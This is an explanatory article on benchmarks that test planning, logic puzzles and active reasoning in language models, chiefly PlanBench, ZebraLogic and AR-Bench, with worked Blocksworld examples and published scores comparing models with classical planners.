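# Benchmarks for planning, logic puzzles and active reasoning in language models: PlanBench, ZebraLogic and interactive deduction tasks

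## How do these benchmarks differ from question-answering tests?

PlanBench, ZebraLogic and AR-Bench are benchmarks for language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A benchmark is a standard set of problems, called instances, with a fixed method of marking that lets researchers compare models. In all three benchmarks, the model must find a solution by search or deduction. *PlanBench*, by Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023), requires sequences of actions, such as the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. *ZebraLogic*, by Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), consists of logic puzzles in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house and what each resident drinks or does for a hobby. AR-Bench (Active Reasoning Benchmark), from *From Passive to Active Reasoning* by Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), gives the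 model too little information at the start, so the model has to ask for the rest, for instance by questioning the suspects in a murder case.

A question-answering test is a fixed list of questions with stored answers. The three benchmarks each differ from this format in their own way, and only AR-Bench requires the model to gather information.

### Language models and prompts

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this pre-training exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Developers then train it further for particular uses. The text that a user or tester gives the model is called the prompt.

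A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares models with and without reasoning on a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it drowns. The model without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube", then gave a strained justification for each line. The reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean.

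Reasoning tokens are the tokens that a reasoning model produces before its final answer. Some companies hide them from users, but they can still be counted. On ZebraLogic puzzles, Lin and colleagues counted an average of about 5,350 hidden reasoning tokens for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model not trained as a reasoning model, wrote about 540 tokens of reasoning. Producing more of these tokens takes more computing time, but it gives the model room to try a possibility, run into a contradiction and go back.

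Testers also choose how many solved examples to put in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt has none, a one-shot prompt has one, and a few-shot prompt has several. Valmeekam and colleagues include one solved block problem in their main planning task, and Lin and colleagues include one solved puzzle. Zhou and colleagues use zero-shot prompts when they compare models on AR-Bench.

### What a fixed list of questions measures

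*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a static benchmark as a set of prompts, their expected outputs, and a function that scores the model's outputs against them. A well-known example is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Its 15,908 multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Students collected them by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. In the original set-up, the model assigned a probability to each of the letters A to D, and a program checked whether the most likely letter matched the stored answer. Random guessing would score 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 43.9%, and Hendrycks and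 colleagues estimated that experts would score about 90%.

That single percentage covers very different kinds of work. One MMLU question asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Anyone who has learned the term "appeal to ignorance" can answer, but the term can't be derived from the question. Another question states that 4 daps equal 7 yaps and that 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and asks how many daps make 42 baps. The units are invented, so the solver can't recall the answer and has to convert 42 baps into 70 yaps and then into 40 daps.

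Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, use the fallacy question to separate three ways of reaching a correct answer. Memorization reproduces a sequence of words from the training data. Comprehension, in their sense, relies on learned associations that still hold when the wording changes. Reasoning is a search through intermediate steps, in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the search has found so far. A correct letter on an MMLU question doesn't show which of the three the model used.

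It is less certain how far recall dominates the MMLU total. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 downloadable models to 14,042 of its questions and concluded that the total mainly reflects fact retrieval. More than three quarters of the questions are outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and a model's overall rank follows its accuracy on these non-technical questions more closely than its accuracy on the technical ones. The top fifty models by total score leave out about 22% of the top fifty for technical subjects.

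This evidence is weaker than the conclusion. Paquin and Jain use the split between technical and other subjects as a stand-in for the split between reasoning and recall, although they concede that college biology takes a good deal of memory and formal logic takes inference. They also estimate a correlation of 0.965 between ability in the two groups, so a model that did well in one nearly always did well in the other. They cite more direct evidence from Wang and colleagues, who had earlier found that prompting models to reason step by step did not raise MMLU scores and sometimes lowered them, but brought large gains on a harder successor test. Together, the results support the modest claim that a total MMLU score does not show how much reasoning a model used to get it.

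A fixed public list is also open to contamination, which is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Chen and colleagues regard this risk as unavoidable for static benchmarks, because researchers publish the questions on the internet and developers gather training text there. They also count a test question as contaminated if it differs from a training example only by an added opening sentence. A model that has trained on the question about daps and yaps, together with its answer, can give the right letter without doing any arithmetic. Outsiders can seldom rule this out, because many developers keep their training data secret.

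Even when a model has never seen a question, practice on similar ones can change how it reaches the answer. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school mathematics questions with one that has seen 10,000. A new question may require real search from the first model, while the second may only need to apply a familiar pattern.

### Generated instances, adjustable difficulty and checking by rule

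Valmeekam and colleagues designed PlanBench because earlier claims about planning rested on everyday tasks, where a tester cannot easily tell whether a model is planning or recalling knowledge of the world. Lin and colleagues similarly designed ZebraLogic to exclude subject knowledge, control the complexity of each problem, limit leakage into training data and mark answers objectively. Both groups therefore wrote programs to generate the problems.

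PlanBench's generator chooses objects, a starting state and a goal at random. ZebraLogic's generator fills in a random solution and derives clues from it. For AR-Bench, a program lists all 5,040 four-digit numbers without a repeated digit as secrets for a guessing game. The language model GPT-4o expands short outlines into the benchmark's murder cases and other mysteries, which people then check. Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023), who introduced *MuSR*, a benchmark of generated stories, explain that once models can solve a collection of hand-written mysteries, collecting replacements is slow and expensive, but a generator can supply new and harder ones.

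That protection depends on someone running the generator again. PlanBench's main Blocksworld set has 600 published block-stacking problems, and ZebraLogic has 1,000 published puzzles. Anyone who reuses them is testing on a fixed list that can enter training data, just as MMLU can.

A generator can also let researchers adjust difficulty. ZebraLogic puzzles range from two houses with two attributes each to six houses with six, and PlanBench problems can involve more objects and longer plans. Researchers can then measure how accuracy changes as the problems grow, whereas MMLU offers only rough labels such as "High School" and "Professional". AR-Bench has no comparable scale. Its testers can vary the number of questions a model may ask, normally 25, but this doesn't change the puzzle itself.

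The benchmarks also differ in how they mark answers. A stored answer is correct only if the person who recorded it was correct, and Paquin and Jain cite an estimated labelling error rate of 6.49% in MMLU. PlanBench instead uses a validator, a program that executes a proposed plan and checks that every step is legal and that the plan reaches the goal. In one published example, the goal was to have an orange block on top of a red one. The stored plan took four moves, while GPT-4's took six because it unnecessarily lifted the red block off a blue one first. The validator accepted GPT-4's plan, which a comparison with the stored text would have rejected.

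ZebraLogic's marking program compares the model's grid with a stored one. This is reliable because a solver confirmed, during puzzle generation, that only one grid fits the clues. In AR-Bench's number game, a program replies to each guess by fixed rules and compares the final answer with the secret number. AR-Bench's murder cases each have a stored culprit, and a program marks its story puzzles by how much the model's explanation overlaps with a reference explanation.

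### Passive and active reasoning

Zhou and colleagues mainly distinguish tasks by what the model knows at the start, which none of these three properties changes. In passive reasoning, the problem statement contains all the information needed for the solution, while in active reasoning the model must first obtain missing information through questions or actions. Their example is a doctor, who must ask about symptoms and order examinations before making a diagnosis.

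One of their murder cases can be used for both forms. Someone has killed the historian Jonathan Reed in a library with a brass candlestick, and there are five suspects, each with a written account of the day. The librarian, Clara Whitmore, heard Reed quarrelling with the archaeologist Evelyn Carter, still heard raised voices at 4:30 and saw Carter leave at 4:45, visibly upset. Carter's own account contains a confession.

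In a passive version, the prompt would include every account except Carter's. The model would have to compare times and motives, which might be difficult, but it would already have the evidence against Carter. Sprague and colleagues built mysteries of this kind, about 1,000 words long, in which the murderer has the means, a motive and an opportunity, while the innocent suspect has only two of the three. Their method inspired the generator behind AR-Bench.

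AR-Bench hides the suspects' accounts from the model. The model receives the place and rough time of the crime, the weapon and a short description of each person, and it questions one suspect per round. A second language model, the answerer, can see the suspect's account and replies on the suspect's behalf. Zhou and colleagues reproduce a run in which GPT-4o failed to solve the case. GPT-4o asked one suspect, Whitmore, whether anything unusual or suspicious had happened in the library that evening. The answerer replied that Whitmore had left at 5:30 and that everything had seemed normal. Whitmore's account included a quarrel, but the question was too broad to bring it out.

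A model can get the active version wrong because it misjudged the evidence or because it never obtained it. AR-Bench gives an outcome score for the final answer and a process score for how much of the needed information the model's questions uncovered.

The table compares the three benchmarks with MMLU.

| Property | MMLU | PlanBench | ZebraLogic | AR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program generates the instances | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a language model for the stories |
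| Testers can set the difficulty | No | Yes | Yes | No graded scale |
| A program checks the answer against rules | No | Yes | No, but a solver has confirmed that the stored grid is the only solution | No, the marking relies on stored answers |
| The model must obtain information during the task | No | No | No | Yes |

PlanBench and ZebraLogic are single-turn tests with complete information. The model reads one prompt and writes one response. A PlanBench prompt describes the permitted actions, the conditions for each, the starting state and the goal, and a ZebraLogic prompt lists the possible values and all the clues. Zhou and colleagues classify Blocksworld as passive reasoning, along with MMLU. They don't list ZebraLogic, but it fits their definition. Passive tasks can still be difficult. The largest ZebraLogic puzzles, for example, allow about 10<sup>17</sup> arrangements before the solver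 applies any clues.

Even in PlanBench's replanning task, where an unexpected event interrupts a plan, the prompt describes the change and the model only has to write a new plan from the new state. In the Blocksworld version, the block that the hand is holding suddenly turns up on top of another one. A robot in the same situation would first have to notice that the block had moved.

A longer conversation does not by itself make a test active. In a side experiment, Lin and colleagues sent models a second message warning that the answer might be wrong and telling them to look for mistakes, but giving no new clue. In another version, the tester told the model whether its answer was right, but the model still had no question to choose.

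## How does PlanBench test planning?

PlanBench takes its problems and grading tools from automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which programs called classical planners search for sequences of actions. These planners compete on formally defined problems at the International Planning Competition. Valmeekam and colleagues translate problems of this kind into English and give them to language models.

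### Classical planning problems

A classical planning problem consists of a domain, an initial state and a goal. The domain defines which facts can be true and which actions can change them. In Blocksworld, the block-stacking domain, the possible facts include "the red block is on the table" and "the hand is empty". A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. The goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end, and need not mention every block.

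Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen. It also has add effects, the facts that it makes true, and delete effects, the facts that it makes false. If all the preconditions of an action *a* hold in a state *s*, the action produces the new state

*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

Applying an action removes its delete effects from the current state and adds its add effects. All other facts stay the same.

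A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when that action is executed and the final state contains every goal fact. If actions have costs, a valid plan is optimal when no other valid plan has a lower total cost.

Researchers write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which was proposed as a common standard in 1998 (Howey, Long and Fox, *VAL*, 2004). In PDDL, the precondition for putting down a block is `(holding ?ob)`, where `?ob` stands for any block. Because the rules use variables instead of particular blocks, the same domain file works for three blocks or twenty.

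### A Blocksworld plan, step by step

Blocksworld has one hand, a table and some coloured blocks. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. There are four actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table and clear; hand empty | Hand holds X | X on the table; X clear; hand empty |
| Put down X | Hand holds X | X on the table; X clear; hand empty | Hand holds X |
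| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear; hand empty | Hand holds X; Y clear | X on Y; X clear; hand empty |
| Stack X on Y | Hand holds X; Y clear | X on Y; X clear; hand empty | Hand holds X; Y clear |

Putting a block down reverses picking it up, and stacking a block reverses unstacking it. A legal move can therefore make the plan longer, but it can never make the goal unreachable.

In the example from the previous section, the red block starts on the blue one and the yellow block on the orange one. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one. The table goes through the four steps of the reference plan.

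| Action | Position of the blocks | Clear blocks | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Initial state) | Red on blue, yellow on orange; blue and orange on the table | Red, yellow | Empty |
| Unstack yellow from orange | Red on blue; blue and orange on the table | Red, orange | Holds yellow |
| Put down yellow | Red on blue; blue, orange and yellow on the table | Red, orange, yellow | Empty |
| Pick up orange | Red on blue; blue and yellow on the table | Red, yellow | Holds orange |
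| Stack orange on red | Orange on red, red on blue; blue and yellow on the table | Orange, yellow | Empty |

The hand can't pick up orange at the start because yellow is on top of it. Stacking yellow on red would free the hand, but orange has to go on red, so yellow goes on the table. Two blocks have to move and each move takes two actions, so no plan can be shorter than four steps.

GPT-4's six-step plan unnecessarily moved the red block to the table, but it counted as correct in plan generation because the goal did not specify where that block should end up. In the cost-optimal version of the problem, each action takes one minute and the task is to find the quickest plan. GPT-4 gave the same six actions and correctly calculated a total of six minutes, but the answer was wrong because a four-minute plan exists.

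### From generated problem to mark

Valmeekam and colleagues added filters to a problem generator from the planning competition. The generator produces an initial state and a goal in PDDL. A classical planner, Fast Downward, then finds a reference plan, which supplies the solved example in the prompt and the optimal cost for marking.

A translation program turns the PDDL into English. It has a template sentence for each type of fact and each action, fills in the colours and joins the sentences to form the prompt.

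Writing the problems in English rather than PDDL affects the scores. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, a companion study from 2023, Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same 600 Blocksworld problems in both forms. With one solved example, GPT-4 solved 206 in English and 75 in PDDL.

A program then translates the model's reply back into PDDL. The solved example shows the model how to format its answer, with one action per line and a marker at the end. The program reads the verb in each line as the action and the nouns as the blocks. If it can't reasonably extract a plan, the answer counts as wrong.

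In the last step, PlanBench validates the plan with VAL, which Howey and colleagues first developed to check several thousand plans from the third International Planning Competition. Starting from the initial state, VAL goes through the plan in order, checking each action's preconditions and then updating the state. It then compares the final state with the goal.

Extraction is less dependable than validation, because a good plan in an unexpected layout can fail before it reaches VAL. *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, did better on PlanBench's problems when the prompt asked for plain text without formatting. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found that o1-preview did not always keep to the required layout, so they changed the extraction method and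 had a smaller language model, GPT-4o-mini, translate its answers into PDDL before validation.

### The eight tasks

Only two of PlanBench's eight tasks are full planning problems. Plan generation tests whether a model can find any valid plan, and cost-optimal planning tests whether it can find one with the lowest total cost. In Blocksworld every action has the same cost, so the lowest-cost plan is the shortest. Costs differ in Logistics, PlanBench's other original domain, where trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. Loading or unloading takes one minute, a drive takes two and a flight takes five.

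The other six tasks isolate smaller skills that a planner might use. Valmeekam and colleagues give Blocksworld examples of all six, with GPT-4's answers.

In plan verification, the model doesn't have to search for a plan, but must judge whether a given one works. If the plan fails, the model must also identify either the first illegal action and one of its unmet preconditions, or a goal fact that the plan doesn't achieve. In the paper's example, the plan stops after picking up the orange block, and GPT-4 correctly replied that the orange block was not yet on the red one.

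Reasoning about plan execution tests only whether a model can keep track of a changing state. The model receives a legal sequence of actions and must list the facts that hold afterwards. In one example, the only action was unstacking the yellow block from the orange one. GPT-4's whole answer was wrong only because it listed the blue block as clear when the red block was still on top of it.

Replanning tests whether a model can abandon a plan that no longer fits the situation. In Logistics, the unexpected event moves a package from its truck or aeroplane to a random location. In the printed Blocksworld example, the event happens to put the orange block on the red one, which was the goal. GPT-4 replied that no further action was necessary, and the marking program accepted the empty plan.

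Robustness to goal reformulation tests whether a model recognises a goal it has just seen in another form. The new problem has the same initial state as the solved example. One version reorders the goal facts, another removes some of them, and a third turns a partial goal into a full one. A model can solve the first two by repeating the example plan, but GPT-4 did not always do so. In the printed example, the goal has only one fact, so reordering changes nothing and the prompt already contains a correct four-step plan. GPT-4 still wrote a valid six-step plan.

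In the plan reuse task, the beginning of the example plan is enough to solve the new problem, and the model has to recognise where to stop. The printed example seems to contain a marking error. The goal includes having the red block on the blue block, but GPT-4's plan is marked as a success even though it leaves the red block on the table. It is unclear whether the same error affected the published scores.

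Plan generalization tests whether a model can pick up a procedure from an example and apply it to a different problem. A fixed program with loops and conditions produces the example plan, for instance by adding loose blocks to a tower one at a time. GPT-4 got the printed problem wrong because it stacked three blocks on the silver one and later tried to pick up the silver block, which was no longer clear. It needed to build the tower from the bottom up, as the example did. *PLANET* (2025), a survey of planning benchmarks, also treats reusable solutions as part of what distinguishes planning from ad hoc problem-solving.

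### The problems and their obfuscated versions

PlanBench's main set contains 600 Blocksworld instances and 285 Logistics instances. The plan generalization task uses a separate set of 500 Blocksworld instances because it needs problems that a fixed procedure can solve. Each problem can appear in several tasks and in several wordings, which brings the total to about 26,250 prompts. Valmeekam and colleagues later added a third domain, Depots, for every task except plan generalization.

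The Blocksworld problems are small. Five blocks can be arranged in only 501 ways when the hand is empty, far fewer than the largest ZebraLogic puzzles allow. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues found that Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in an average of 0.265 seconds each. A language model that fails on these problems has probably lost track of which blocks are clear or chosen its moves in the wrong order, since the number of possibilities is manageable.

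Many of the prompts use obfuscation, which replaces meaningful names with others but keeps the logical structure. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast" and "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony". Another version uses random strings of letters and numbers. A classical planner treats these versions as the same problem, but a language model can no longer draw on what it has read about blocks and hands. GPT-4 scored far lower on them than on the original Blocksworld. The planning researcher Drew McDermott brought this technique to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that planners did not depend on a particular domain.

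### GPT-4's scores in 2023

Valmeekam and colleagues published first results on the ordinary Blocksworld problems for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT-3. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they are still the clearest published comparison of the eight tasks.

| Task | GPT-4 | InstructGPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | 34.3% | 6.8% |
| Cost-optimal planning | 33.0% | 5.8% |
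| Plan verification | 58.6% | 12.0% |
| Reasoning about plan execution | 31.8% | 0.6% |
| Replanning | 48.1% | 6.6% |
| Plan generalization | 28.2% | 9.8% |
| Plan reuse | 65.3% | 17.0% |
| Goal reformulation: facts reordered | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Goal reformulation: full goal to partial | 87.0% | 77.8% |
| Goal reformulation: partial goal to full | 58.0% | 60.5% |

The models scored highest on tasks in which the prompt already contains much of the answer. InstructGPT-3 could hardly plan, yet it slightly outscored GPT-4 on two of the three goal-reformulation tasks. An average over all the tasks would therefore have overstated both models' planning ability.

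The low score for plan execution is harder to interpret. Predicting the result of a legal sequence of actions requires no search, but GPT-4 did slightly worse on it than on plan generation. The scoring may explain part of this, because a predicted state must be right in every fact, whereas a model can write a valid plan without stating which blocks are clear.

GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 problems in plan generation and 198 of 600 in cost-optimal planning. This suggests that its valid plans were usually the shortest possible and rarely included detours like the one in the worked example.

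People did much better. In the companion study, Valmeekam and colleagues gave each of 50 participants the rules, a solved example and one problem drawn at random from the 600. Thirty-nine of them (78%) wrote a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were optimal, although participants weren't asked for optimal plans. The other 11 plans all contained an illegal action. Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of human accuracy, but the gap of more than 40 percentage points is too large to be due to chance.

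The companion study also gave GPT-3 additional training. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 had solved 6 of the 600 problems. After training on 1,000 other Blocksworld problems with their plans, it solved 122. Valmeekam and colleagues regard this as a limited improvement, since about four fifths of the problems remained unsolved. But the twentyfold increase shows that practice on generated problems can raise a score even when none of the test problems are in the training data.

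### What later papers mean by "PlanBench"

In later papers, a "PlanBench score" usually refers to plan generation on the 600 Blocksworld instances, which have three to five blocks and need between 2 and 16 steps. This usage began with the benchmark's creators, Valmeekam and colleagues, who write that they repeatedly tested new models on this fixed set after PlanBench first appeared in 2022. They had intended PlanBench to be an extensible set of tools, of which these problems were only one part. Until reasoning models arrived, no language model had come close to solving the whole set, so even the easiest part of PlanBench was hard enough to show progress.

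The project's public results table, in the code repository *LLMs and Planning*, has the same narrow focus. It covers the 600 problems, two obfuscated versions of them and 110 larger Blocksworld problems, with no column for Logistics, verification or replanning. The table's 97.8% for o1-preview is a score for plan generation on the 600 ordinary problems. Its results come from zero-shot prompts, whereas the 2023 baseline prompts for plan generation included one solved example.

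*Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024), a study of planning backwards from the goal, also uses only part of PlanBench, taking its Blocksworld problems from the plan-generation task. It leaves the problems unchanged but replaces the prompt, because models often misread the initial state in the original wording.

Researchers who need harder problems can still use the generator. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to correct their own mistakes, uses PlanBench's framework to produce 9,132 new problems with 3 to 12 blocks. Results on such problems are not comparable with results on the 600, even though the same generator produced both.

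### What PlanBench leaves out

In the companion study, Valmeekam and colleagues divide real-world planning into two stages. Someone planning a wedding, for example, has to discover which actions are available and what they do, then put suitable ones in a workable order. The researchers expect language models to be good at the first stage because it depends on broad knowledge. PlanBench tests only the second, since the prompt lists every action with its conditions.

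Every action in PlanBench also has exactly the effects that the prompt describes, so a block never slips from the hand. No information is hidden, so all eight tasks, including replanning, test passive reasoning.

Time plays almost no role in PlanBench. Actions happen one after another, so two trucks in Logistics can't save time by driving simultaneously. The minutes in cost-optimal planning are simply added up. Fox and Long's *PDDL2.1* extended PDDL to cover time and limited resources, partly because of interest in applications such as planetary rovers, but PlanBench does not use these features.

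The original benchmark contains no unsolvable problems, so it does not test whether a model can recognise that no plan exists. It also does not measure how much time or money an answer takes. Valmeekam and colleagues explain that this mattered less for earlier language models, whose running time depended only on the length of their output. Reasoning models can take very different amounts of time and money on different problems, so the 2024 study added cost measurements. It also added a set of unsolvable problems.

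PlanBench gives no partial credit. A plan with one illegal step in sixteen gets the same mark as an empty answer, and Valmeekam and colleagues suggest partial marking as a possible improvement. In a companion study, they marked GPT-4's Blocksworld plans again under looser rules that ignored actions' preconditions and delete effects, so the hand could pick up a covered block or hold several blocks at once. About 39% of the plans still failed to reach the goal, which means that many of GPT-4's failures were more than a single illegal move in an otherwise sound plan.

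## How well do language models plan now?

The best language models of early 2026 solve about as many hard competition problems as the best classical planners if any valid plan counts. In mid-2024, every language model still failed on more than a third of PlanBench's 600 small Blocksworld problems, and the improvement since then came with reasoning models.

### OpenAI's o1 on PlanBench

In September 2024, a week after OpenAI released o1-preview, Valmeekam and colleagues tested it on the 600 problems, and it solved 97.8%. The best ordinary language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper reasoning model, solved 56.6%.

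o1-preview did much worse on larger problems. Valmeekam and colleagues generated 110 Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, each needing at least 20 steps. o1-preview solved 26 of them (23.6%), mostly ones that needed fewer than 28 steps. These prompts were in PDDL rather than English, which may explain part of the drop, but accuracy also fell within the set as the plans grew longer. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had limited the number of reasoning tokens, which could have held the score down too.

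One of the printed answers shows how such a plan can fail. The problem starts with six blocks in a single tower, ordered d, b, f, e, c, a from top to bottom, and the goal is a tower in a different order. o1-preview put d on the table and then stacked b on c, although e and f were still on top of c, when it should have left b on the table until c was clear.

The same study tested whether o1-preview could recognise when no plan exists. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 of the original problems unsolvable by adding a condition to the goal, such as requiring block c to be on d while d is on c. o1-preview correctly answered that there was no plan in 27% of cases. In 19% it returned an empty plan without explanation, and in the other 54% it wrote out a full plan that could not work. It gave odd justifications for some wrong answers, in one case counting block a as being on c because a was on b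 and b was on c. Earlier models had almost never identified an unsolvable problem, so 27% was an improvement. Later test suites also include unsolvable problems. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) has a Blocksworld goal that requires a circular tower and a Logistics problem in which the destination city has lost its only truck.

o1-preview was also expensive. It cost $42.12 per 100 problems, about 65 times as much as GPT-4o, and took an average of 40 seconds for each ordinary Blocksworld problem. Fast Downward needs about 0.27 seconds and costs almost nothing to run on a personal computer.

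### Competition problems

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses a much harder test. A 2026 revision added newer models. The test has 45 newly generated tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Using new tasks reduces the risk that they appeared in a model's training data. The Blocksworld tasks have between 5 and 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench's standard problems.

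Each model received the domain and the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not write a search program or call a planner. Like PlanBench, this test measures passive reasoning. VAL checked the plans, and any valid plan counted as correct, regardless of length.

Corrêa and colleagues ran three classical planners on the same tasks, allowing each 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA is a common baseline in studies of language models. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain.

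| Domain | Task | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles with several robots | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 |
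| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked places on a grid | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 |
| Total (of 360) | | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 245 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most tasks, 11 more than Scorpion Maidu, the best of the planners. GPT-5 was level with LAMA.

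Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu, 11 tasks out of 360, is small, especially with one attempt per task, and it depends on the choice of domains. Gemini solved 36 more tasks in Childsnack and Spanner, but 31 fewer in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would have led by 211 to 201. The results support the claim that the best models are now comparable to the best planners, but they don't establish that the models are better.

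Corrêa and colleagues observe that language models do particularly well in domains with repetitive action patterns, such as Childsnack and Spanner. In Childsnack, each child needs a sandwich, and the actions are much the same for each child. But repetition can't be the whole explanation. In Miconic, a lift can also serve its passengers one after another, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro missed nine Miconic tasks that all three planners solved. Plan length may be the problem there, since the tasks have up to 470 passengers, LAMA's plans for them have up to 1,438 steps, and one illegal step invalidates a plan. Even so, GPT-5 produced a valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps.

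Sokoban is difficult because the agent can push a box but never pull it, so one careless push into a corner can make the goal unreachable. This can't happen in Blocksworld. Sokoban was also hard for the planners, none of which solved more than 22 of the 45 tasks. The models' clearest weakness is Rovers, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fewer than half as many tasks as LAMA.

This ability is recent. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, and GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025, solved 20. GPT-5, released that August, solved 205, and Corrêa and colleagues think its training for reasoning probably explains the improvement. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro solved 233, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, solved 157.

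Gemini's visible reasoning suggests that it often solved Blocksworld problems by moving every block to the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. This always works, but it wastes moves whenever part of a tower is already in the right order. A test that accepts any valid plan doesn't penalise the extra moves.

### Do models find the shortest plans?

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined plan length in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), testing Google's own Gemini 3 Pro. They designed Blocksworld problems for which a formula gives the length of the shortest plan, so they did not need a planner to find it.

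In the simpler problems, the goal is a single tower, and each of its blocks starts in a different tower. Every block lying on top of a goal block has to go to the table, which takes two actions. The bottom block of the goal tower stays where it is. Each of the other goal blocks then takes two more actions, one to pick it up and one to stack it. The lowest possible cost is therefore

*C*<sub>opt</sub> = Σ<sub>*b*∈*T*</sub> 2 · depth(*b*) + 2(|*T*| − 1)

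Here *T* is the set of goal blocks, |*T*| is their number, and depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of block *b* at the start.

The formula also gives the right length for the PlanBench example in which the orange block has to go on the red one. The orange block has one block on top of it and the red block has none, so the plan needs 2 · (1 + 0) + 2 · (2 − 1) = 4 steps, the same as the reference plan. The smallest problem in one of the new sets has 50 blocks in six towers, and block b3 has to go on b16. Seven blocks are above b3 and three are above b16, so the shortest plan has 2 · (7 + 3) + 2 · (2 − 1) = 22 steps.

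Bohnet and colleagues made four sets of problems, each growing in a different way. The table shows how many Gemini 3 Pro and LAMA solved, according to the paper's appendix.

| Problem set | What grows | Problems | Gemini 3 Pro: valid plans | Gemini 3 Pro: optimal plans | LAMA: valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge | Height and number of towers, number of goal blocks | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
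| High Towers | Height of 12 towers, with one block to retrieve | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Harvest | Number of towers, with one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Interleaved Harvest | Number of towers, with two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |

The abstract reports that language models follow the theoretical optimum with "near-perfect precision". This holds for the Grand Challenge and High Towers, where all 29 valid plans were optimal, but not for Harvest, where one of Gemini's valid plans took 456 steps when 268 would have been enough. Across all four sets, Gemini 3 Pro solved 61 of 174 problems, 43 of them optimally.

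The paper's success rates for Harvest are inconsistent. The main text gives about 58% for both the standard and the interleaved version, but the appendix lists 14 valid plans out of 43 (33%) for the standard version and 18 out of 50 (36%) for the interleaved version. The shares of optimal plans in the main text, 21% and 10%, match the appendix.

These percentages depend on how large the researchers made the problems, and the largest were well beyond the size at which Gemini began to fail. In the Grand Challenge, Gemini 3 Pro solved the 15 smallest problems, including one that needed 422 steps, but only one of the larger ones.

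In the three simpler sets, finding the shortest plan is also easier than it sounds. A solver can handle each tower separately by finding the goal block and clearing whatever is on top. This gives the shortest plan, so the solver never has to compare alternatives. In the interleaved version, each tower contains two goal blocks, and the order of moves matters across towers. Gemini 3 Pro still found valid plans, but they were typically 25% to 35% too long. LAMA found optimal plans for the problems with eight and ten towers, where Gemini's plans were each 26 steps too long. On the larger problems that LAMA could solve, its plans were much longer than Gemini's.

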